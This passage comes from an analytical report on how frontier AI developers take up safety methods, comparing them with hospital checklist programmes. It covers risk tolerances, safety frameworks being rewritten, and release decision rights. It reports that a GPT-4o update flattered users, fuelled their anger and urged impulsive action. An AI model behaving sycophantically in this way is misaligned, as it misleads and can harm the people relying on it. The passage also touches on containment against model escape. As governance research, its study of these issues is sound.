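5. Each unit had to collect its infection rate every month and look at it.
6. The leaders relied mostly on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that lagged behind.

Joining also required a letter of commitment signed by the hospital's chief executive, and the project leader in each unit was expected to spend about a tenth of their working time on the programme.

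This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction. Nobody systematically observed the units while the programme ran, and two of the five authors had helped lead it. The account also can't show which of the six reasons mattered most, or whether the programme would have worked with only two or three of them.

### What the English units did with it

The evidence from England is better on this point because researchers observed care directly. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their care, staff in five said it had boosted work they had already started, and staff in 11 said it had changed little.

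Staff in the transformed unit had not known that their infection rate was high, and the figures shocked them. A young senior doctor put together a team of doctors and nurses to bring the rate down. Senior nurses watched catheter insertions and interrupted when they saw a mistake, even when a senior doctor made it. The rate fell to zero.

Elsewhere, some units using the same tools dismissed a high infection rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, even when they hadn't collected the data carefully enough to know. Most units struggled to involve hospital executives. One nurse said that after executives emailed to ask why the unit hadn't submitted its data, staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted the catheters.

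The programme also differed from the original. A government agency ran it, and many staff saw it as one more order from above. Units met at two training events and then hardly at all. The core practices had been national policy since 2007, so staff in many units thought they had already dealt with the problem. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

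Many of the 11 low-impact units followed the practices well, as did the two units outside the programme, so low impact did not necessarily mean failure. These units had adopted the practices because of earlier campaigns, local leaders or professional pressure. This somewhat weakens the case for any particular institutional arrangement, because hospitals reached the same good practice in several ways.

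### Competing explanations

Weak study designs, rather than how hospitals took up the methods, might explain most of the difference in results. A before-and-after study can't separate a method's effect from the effects of other changes, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Urbach and colleagues suggest this may have inflated the early results for the checklist. They add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With about 100 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce around five significant changes. Any of the six hospitals that improved could have written up its experience as a success.

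The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, so the weakness of that design isn't automatically a reason to prefer its result. But surgery tends to get safer over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was. For catheters, Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals to the Michigan programme and found that it improved on the general trend, which makes Michigan's success harder to dismiss as an illusion.

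Earlier campaigns explain England's result better than its lower starting rate does. They had already spread the method to the units waiting to join the programme, which left the programme with little to add. The starting rate also matters, because almost two thirds of English units reported no infections in a typical month and had little left to gain. But the overall rate still fell by 60%, so there was room for improvement.

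Chopra and Shojania (2012), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, offer two more possible explanations. Chlorhexidine and clean hands may account for most of the drop in infections, with teamwork and culture adding little. Or infections may have fallen less than reported. Units find infections by testing blood, and doctors who believe they have solved the problem may order fewer tests. They think this second explanation is particularly likely for England, where most units already followed the technical practices when they joined.

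### Formal compliance and real use

An organisation complies formally with a safety method when its records show that staff carried out the required steps. It uses the method in practice when staff carry out those steps in a way that can change what happens next. An organisation can comply fully on paper without using the method at all. For example, a nurse can tick every item on a surgical checklist when nobody in the room has stopped to listen.

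Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, as The Hospitalist reports in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence might explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, even though it was compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Much of that difference probably reflects selection rather than the benefit of using the checklist, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish the form.

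In the English catheter programme, only eight of the 17 participating units understood that someone should go through the checklist while the doctor was inserting the catheter, and only two always did so. Others filled it in afterwards as a record, when it was too late to prevent a missed step.

Formal compliance is worth much more for some methods than for others. Chopra and Shojania point out that antibiotics before surgery work whether or not the team communicates well. Doctors will use chlorhexidine once it is the only antiseptic their hospital stocks. In Michigan, the organisers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock it. At the start of the project, 19% of hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter, 64% had it on their catheter carts. But a pause to discuss the operation achieves nothing if the team does it only to complete the checklist.

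Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same problem. They warn of "symbolic compliance" and describe model audits and documentation as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Their evidence comes mainly from disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Such cases show how formal compliance can hide danger, but not how often, because they leave out organisations that complied in the same way and had no accident.

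### What carries over to AI developers

In AI safety too, a method's effect depends on how people use it, though some methods depend on this more than others. An automatic filter is closer to chlorhexidine, while a test before release is closer to the surgical pause because it helps only if someone acts on the result. We can therefore learn little about a method's effect from how many models a company tested or how many sessions it monitored, just as we could learn little from Ontario's 98% checklist compliance.

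The hospital studies are also a reason to distrust success stories from a single developer. If a company adds a safeguard and incidents fall, the cause may be the safeguard, a better model, or an industry-wide trend.

Other features of the hospital studies don't carry over.

Handwashing works much the same way from year to year, but AI safety methods have to keep up with new models and with users who try to get around them. A developer could fully adopt a method and find a year later that it no longer works.

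**Countable outcomes.** Pronovost and colleagues had 375,757 days of catheter use to work with, and researchers still argue about how to count infections. Developers can count some harms, such as abusive images, but nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate. (Serious nuclear accidents are also rare, and research on nuclear plants often looks at safety culture instead.)

Hospital researchers could compare many similar intensive care units, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and they differ in size, products and ownership. Even if they were as alike as intensive care units, a sample of five would easily miss the most interesting case. Someone who picked five of the 17 English units at random would have about a 71% chance of missing the one that was transformed.

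Michigan's hospitals faced little commercial competition over safety. A hospital doesn't lose patients to a rival because its doctors wash their hands, and Michigan's units could discuss their failures with one another with little risk. AI developers compete for users, and one that describes a weakness in its safeguards may help attackers as well as rivals. Pressure to do what others were doing probably helped Michigan, but if the leading AI companies start dropping a safeguard, the same pressure could lead other developers to drop it too.

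## Standardised risk management

The units in Michigan's catheter programme counted infections every month, so staff could see when their unit was doing badly. Advocates of standardised risk management want AI developers to have a comparable routine for severe risks. If it works, nobody has to argue for a safety method each time it is needed, because the routine already includes it.

Risk management is a process that an organisation repeats for as long as it does something risky. Staff identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how harmful each outcome is, and treat the risks that are too large by adding safeguards or not going ahead. They also govern the process by deciding who does each job and who checks the work. The process is standardised if the organisation follows it the same way for every system, whoever is in charge.

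A safety framework is a policy document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The developer may follow this process more or less closely than the document suggests.

A technical standard is a specification written by a standards body for many organisations to use. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. None of these documents sets a limit on acceptable risk from a frontier model, so each organisation has to set its own. A law can go further and require a company to have a process or publish a framework,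 as California's SB 53 does.

### A tolerance, two indicators and a rule

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, complain that developers' safety frameworks mostly ignore what older industries have learned about managing risk. Most of the group work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They propose a scheme with four parts:

- **A risk tolerance** is the level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Ideally it combines a probability with a severity, such as a chance of at most 1% per year of causing $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to put in figures, the company can describe a scenario and give a probability for that.
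- **A key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, usually its score on a test of some dangerous ability.
- **A key control indicator** is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get past them.
- **An if-then rule** joins the indicators. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold. If it can't, the company puts development on hold until it can.

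The thresholds come from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a harm might happen with a probability for each step. For example, a panel of experts might estimate which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Unlike most benchmark scores, a score on that task then corresponds to an estimated real-world risk.

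Control indicators cover three kinds of safeguard. Containment prevents people from stealing the model and the model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters, limit what users can do with it. Assurance is positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that could give strong guarantees for large language models. For models that might pursue their own aims, the scheme therefore depended on a measurement that researchers had not yet developed.

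The US aviation regulator sets the industry's risk tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances for AI too, and that companies should state their own until regulators do. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

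### An invented example

Campos and colleagues illustrate the rule with a fictional case. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company has to reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They don't derive the numbers. The following example, also with invented figures, shows how a company might use its risk tolerance to set a target for its filters.

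Suppose that 40 criminal groups a year try to use the model for an attack on that scale. Experts estimate that when a model scores 60% on the hacking test, a group with unrestricted use of it has a 0.5% chance of pulling off an attack that would otherwise have failed. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is

40 × 0.005 = 0.20,

or about 20%. (Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, since two groups might both succeed, but the error is tiny for small risks.) If a share *p* of the groups can get past the safeguards, the company stays within its tolerance when

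40 × 0.005 × *p* ≤ 0.01, so *p* ≤ 0.05.

The rule therefore requires the safeguards to stop at least 95% of such groups if a model scores 60%. To check this, the company hires skilled testers to imitate these groups. The testers get through in three of 100 attempts, so the company estimates *p* at 3% and releases the model.

| Hacking score | Chance that a group with unrestricted use succeeds | Largest share that may get past the safeguards | Yearly risk if 3% get past |
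|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.06% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.25% | 2.4% |

Safeguards that were good enough at 60% leave the company well over its risk tolerance at 80%. Once the company has fixed its tolerance, it can only improve the safeguards or hold back the capability. Campos and colleagues note that developers in practice have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so they can often adjust only the capability.

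### Where research comes in

Under this scheme, tests for dangerous abilities provide the risk indicator, research on safeguards provides the means of meeting the control threshold, and red-teaming provides the measurement. A manager who wants to release the 80% model has a direct reason to fund a better filter, because the release has to wait for it. Without the rule, the filter would compete with product features for engineers' time.

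Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management work before the final training run. Staff can build risk models, set thresholds and use earlier AI models to forecast which thresholds the new one will probably cross. This leaves time to prepare slow measures such as better security, and it settles the requirements before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

The best-documented case of such a rule putting research to use is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dates from September 2023 and required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, including substantial help with biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the filters on requests and answers that it needed to meet the stricter standard. It put that standard into force in May 2025. The filters belong to the same line of work as the constitutional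 classifiers, whose share of computing power later fell to about 1%. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now run similar filters against bioweapons requests.

This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and the company might have built the filters anyway. But events unfolded as expected under the scheme. Anthropic got a test result it could no longer dismiss, didn't yet have the safeguard it needed, and then committed money and engineers to building one.

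### What twelve companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, turns the scheme into 65 criteria and scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on each. One criterion is whether the company clearly states the most risk it will accept in each area. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions this and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Criteria that the researchers thought more important count for more.

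Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. At least one company has already written down each of those practices, so it's hard to argue that companies can't commit to them. However, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five leading developers, and a promise may be easier to make for a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous.

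Even the companies' best practices combined would score only 39% for setting tolerances and thresholds. No company had expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of the few exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months.

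No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse. The companies had a rough version of the invented example's hacking score but no equivalent of its 5%. Without such a target, a safeguards team can't show that it has done enough, and its managers can decide what "enough" means after seeing the results.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks and don't measure whether companies follow them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. The criteria come from SaferAI's own scheme, so a company that considers numerical tolerances unscientific will score badly even if it can defend that view. Other raters also rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta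 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind.

### What companies say they have implemented

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. No company scored above C+ overall.

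The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five companies answered it. One question was how far each company had implemented its safety framework.

| Company | SaferAI score for its framework | Index grade for safety frameworks | Its own answer on implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | In progress |
| Meta | 21% | C− | Substantially implemented |
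| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Fully implemented |
| Z.ai | Not assessed | D− | No framework published |

Google DeepMind was the only company to claim that it had fully implemented its framework. OpenAI said it was still implementing its own, which SaferAI scored well above Google DeepMind's. OpenAI may be further behind, but a vague framework is also easier to implement in full. For example, a company that promises to update a safety analysis "if deemed necessary" need not do anything until someone decides an update is necessary. Google DeepMind also qualified its answer, saying it had in place everything required by the policy and by the risks it had detected. Anthropic and Meta chose an answer for which they were invited to name the missing pieces, but neither named any.

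The Future of Life Institute can't check these claims and has to assume they are true. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company, an admission that is more informative than a claim of success. Those tests could still affect the public release, but they came too late for any rule about internal use.

### Commitments rewritten as thresholds come near

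A company that writes its own if-then rule can also rewrite it, and is most tempted to do so when the condition is about to be met. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted them, according to the SaferAI study.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the most important case because its policy was the model for many others. Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

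By early 2026, some thresholds were close. One of them concerned AI research, and a model would cross it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, the company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Anthropic (2026) records the decision in its public history of the policy. A model over the line would have obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the entry-level threshold disappeared. The threshold that remained for AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do when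 it launched the previous model.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks and Anthropic can't yet match them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

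#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

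Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and some of the safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a US research organisation, describes the highest of the security levels it defined as "currently not possible".

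*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, highlights another of the company's arguments, that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any scheme of this kind, because staff have more reason to doubt a test when crossing the threshold would cost their company more.

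They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. If they're right, the revision removed less protection than the headlines implied, but the company with the highest score in SaferAI's study had also never had a firm rule.

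#### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's current framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. When it introduced this clause in April 2025, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. The company also made several thresholds vaguer. The second version set one threshold for AI research at a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. The third replaces those years with "historical rates" and drops the figure. The SaferAI study found no clear justification for these changes, although Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced a concern like Anthropic's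 about slowing down alone. The company did extend the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

The index's reviewers judged that Meta had also weakened its commitment to pausing development. According to SaferAI's assessment, Meta promised in its framework to stop development if safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise no longer applied if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

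#### Moving the goalposts

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called all this a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They are partly concerned about how the clauses interact. Suppose each of four companies may relax its safeguards to match the least careful of the others. Once one lowers its standard, the other three may follow without any of the four breaking a promise.

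Critics outside the panel were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some said that AI companies' safety commitments in general were worthless. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

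The reviewers are right that all four companies moved towards weaker commitments on pausing. If the companies had only been learning from experience, at least one would probably have found its old promise too weak. But Anthropic was much more open about its revision than xAI or Google DeepMind. It explained its reasons at length and kept the safeguards already in force. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer candour about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

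The roadmap still includes research goals, such as an automated way of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws). But missing a goal only embarrasses the company, whereas the old policy was supposed to stop a model if a threshold was missed. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention, both of which are much easier than making the security work.

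Anthropic kept the rule that had produced the bioweapons filters and dropped those it had no affordable method of meeting. It says it met the filter standard at "reasonable costs". The if-then rule seems to have worked where a method was nearly ready and affordable, and failed where it was neither. This may be awkward for advocates of standardisation, since it fits the rival view that methods go unused mostly because they are expensive or immature.

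### Three objections

#### False precision

The numbers in a scheme like this may be little better than guesses. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risk in figures "remains challenging". In the invented example, the safeguards needed depended on the experts' estimate that a group with unrestricted use of the model had a 0.5% chance of success. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%, and the safeguards would have to stop between 75% and 99% of the groups. With the filter that lets 3% through, the risk could be as low as an eighth of the tolerance or as high as three times the tolerance. The 3% is also uncertain, because three successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

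Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. Its first policy required a safety buffer so that tests would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in computing power away from danger. In 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure because the science couldn't support such predictions with confidence.

This is a good reason not to treat a number under the tolerance as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to have no numbers. Unlike the word "severe", numbers let a cautious company take the worst end of the range and require its safeguards to stop 99% of the groups. They also let an outside expert who thinks 0.5% is too low argue for 2%.

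#### Box-ticking

Hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations, with little apparent benefit. An AI developer could likewise run every test on its list as a formality. Campos and colleagues expect this wherever nobody independent checks the work, and warn that the process can become "purely performative".

There are some signs of it at Anthropic. The first version of its policy required a round of tests every three months. The company extended the interval to six months after finding that the schedule had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Those tests may have understated what the models could do. The outside review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year won't necessarily catch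 such problems, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A well-chosen control indicator offers some protection here. Any company can easily meet an indicator like "We carried out red-teaming". It is harder to fake "Skilled attackers got through in fewer than 5% of attempts", as long as the company doesn't deliberately choose weak attackers or tune its filters to the particular attacks in the test.

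#### Freezing immature methods

If a standard names a particular test, companies may keep using it after it stops working. Anthropic's history supports this worry. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. It also removed a rule on how much computing power to spend drawing out a model's abilities, saying specific methods can go out of date. In 2026 it called fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Williams and Freund agree that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

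Campos and colleagues partly avoid the problem by having companies decide how much protection they need before choosing how to provide it. In the invented example, the company must stop 95% of the groups but may use any filter that does so. However, flexibility can make standards less consistent. Anthropic, which now relies on "strong arguments" for safety instead of fixed lists, concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

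A company could keep its risk tolerance fixed and let its methods change, publishing a reason for each change. The SaferAI study recommends change logs for this purpose. The company could then replace an outdated hacking test as soon as it had a better one, but it would have to explain publicly why it wanted to raise its tolerance from 1% to 2% before doing so.

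## Who can delay or stop a model on safety grounds

A rule that a model must wait for better safeguards only works if somebody has the authority to enforce the delay. Decision rights over a release are settled if, before any dispute begins, everyone involved would agree on who may approve, delay or stop it and who may override that decision. If a safety team believes it can block a launch and the product team disagrees, they probably won't find out who is right until the week of the launch.

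### Four powers

A company that gives a safety body "a say" over releases may be giving it any of these powers:

- to advise, which means offering an opinion to whoever decides
- to require a test, so that the release waits until somebody has run it and reported the result
- to veto, which stops the release
- to overrule a veto, which lets the release go ahead after all.

A veto is worth little if the chief executive can immediately overrule it, but overruling it does force the chief executive to take personal responsibility for the release, which may matter later in court or before the board. The power to require a test gets less attention than the veto, although companies can grant it more easily because a test delays the product team by a week or two rather than blocking the launch. A test can also provide evidence about a concern that was previously vague.

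What happens when nobody acts also matters. A release that needs a safety officer's signature waits until the officer signs, but a release that goes ahead by default stops only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to start an argument. The same committee would probably stop more models if releases required a signature.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this model got through the company's review.

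The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, whereas tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

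OpenAI also had experienced model designers test each new version by talking to it. Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered delaying the update in response, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

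The testers could advise, but apparently they could not stop the launch or delay it for another test. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who made the decision, because it uses "we" throughout. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and user trials override the testers' judgment.

#### How much a tester's unease should count

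Willison's criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If a company stopped every launch that felt slightly off to someone, it might stop many good ones.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious flaw that the automated tests miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 30 flawed ones and about 143 sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to

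30 / (30 + 143) ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. If the testers had a veto and used it every time, the company would hold back nearly five sound updates for each flawed one. That is worthwhile only if releasing a flawed update does at least five times as much harm as delaying a sound one. With 500 million users it may well do, but a product manager could reasonably disagree.

Now suppose the testers can only require a targeted test, which catches 80% of the flawed updates sent to it and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. The company would hold back 24 flawed updates and about 14 sound ones. It would miss six flawed updates that a veto would have caught, but wrongly block far fewer sound ones. For vague warnings, the power to require a test looks better than a veto.

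This only works if someone has a suitable test or can build one quickly. OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready for launches, so the rival explanation, that methods go unused because they are immature, is somewhat plausible here too. But the company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had people studying related behaviour, so a tester with the power to demand a test might have got one built sooner.

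#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour, test for sycophancy, and in some cases run an extra trial with volunteers before launch. These rules change which evidence can stop a model, but leave unclear who gives the approval and whether the testers can now insist on stopping a launch.

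Later releases show some sign of an effect. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores alongside its other safety results. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users than with the most recent GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. So sycophancy testing had become part of the launch process, and the behaviour improved. This is weaker evidence that the new blocking rule made a difference, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and might have done so under the old rules after such a public embarrassment. Much better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI held back because its testers objected, despite good trial results.

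### The three lines model

OpenAI's testers belonged to the same part of the company that was building the product. Many other industries have someone outside the team that makes a decision challenge it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the usual scheme for doing this to AI companies.

The first line consists of the researchers, engineers and product managers who create the risk. They are also responsible for managing it, with ultimate responsibility held by an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this ultimate responsibility between several executives because that can leave nobody clearly responsible.

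The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, usually under a chief risk officer. They help, monitor and challenge the first line. An internal advisory group that reviews test results before a release does second-line work.

The third line is internal audit, a permanent unit that checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. Auditors examine whether the company's rules work and whether people follow them, but they normally have no say over a particular release.

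The board sits above all three lines. It can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or reorganise how the company handles risk, and it may delegate some of this work to a safety committee of a few directors. But most directors are part-time and rely on executives for information about the company. Schuett argues that directors need an independent ally inside the company, and regards this as internal audit's job.

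The three lines of defense model could help safety research influence decisions. A researcher who finds a problem takes it to the second line, whose staff are not responsible for launching products. If those staff fail to act, the auditors should notice and tell the board. Schuett also expects the model to expose risks that nobody covers because two teams each assume the other does.

#### Criticisms and evidence

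The scheme has a mixed reputation. Critics cited by Schuett say that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, work too closely with profit-seekers to stay independent, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra layers of control can also create a false sense of security, because everyone relies on someone else to catch mistakes.

The expertise problem may be worse in AI. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, since those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This keeps roles clear, but the people who best understand a worrying result then have to hand it to colleagues who understand it less well.

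In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the three lines of defence model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though being audited may simply make managers feel safer.

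Randomised trials of organisational changes are sometimes feasible, contrary to what Schuett suggests, since researchers randomly assigned hospitals to the Michigan catheter programme. But there are too few frontier developers for a similar trial.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends the third line, internal audit, in particular, but concedes that it adds friction, can be captured by senior managers, and depends on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practices. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, address the friction and distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes decision rights, release gates and the power to override them. They expect governance audits to be the cheapest, because they need little specialised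 equipment and their results stay valid for longer. The results of a model audit go out of date quickly as people find new ways past the model's safeguards.

For example, a governance auditor could check whether each required approval for a company's last ten releases came before the launch, and how often executives went against their advisers. This requires access to internal records but no knowledge of how to train a model. Timing is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days, so three models might come out between annual audits.

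### What companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies on how their published frameworks describe risk governance. The median score is 20%, and scores range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that combined the best existing commitments would score 75%, which is 55 points above the median and a wider gap than for any other part of risk management.

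Companies have mostly written down how their executives decide whether to go ahead with a model, but much less about who can challenge those executives. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make this decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive risk officer. None had a central team coordinating all its work on AI risk.

Some of the best marks went to companies outside the leading group. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk that includes its top lawyer and its head of technology risk. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, for placing its framework under its existing audit procedures, though it is unclear whether its auditors examine the risks or only check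 compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked at the same question in their July 2026 index and had similar complaints.

| Company | SaferAI governance score | Who decides on a release, according to its framework | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (policy before February 2026) | Unclear whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them |
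| OpenAI | 35% | Company leadership, subject to the board | Leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group |
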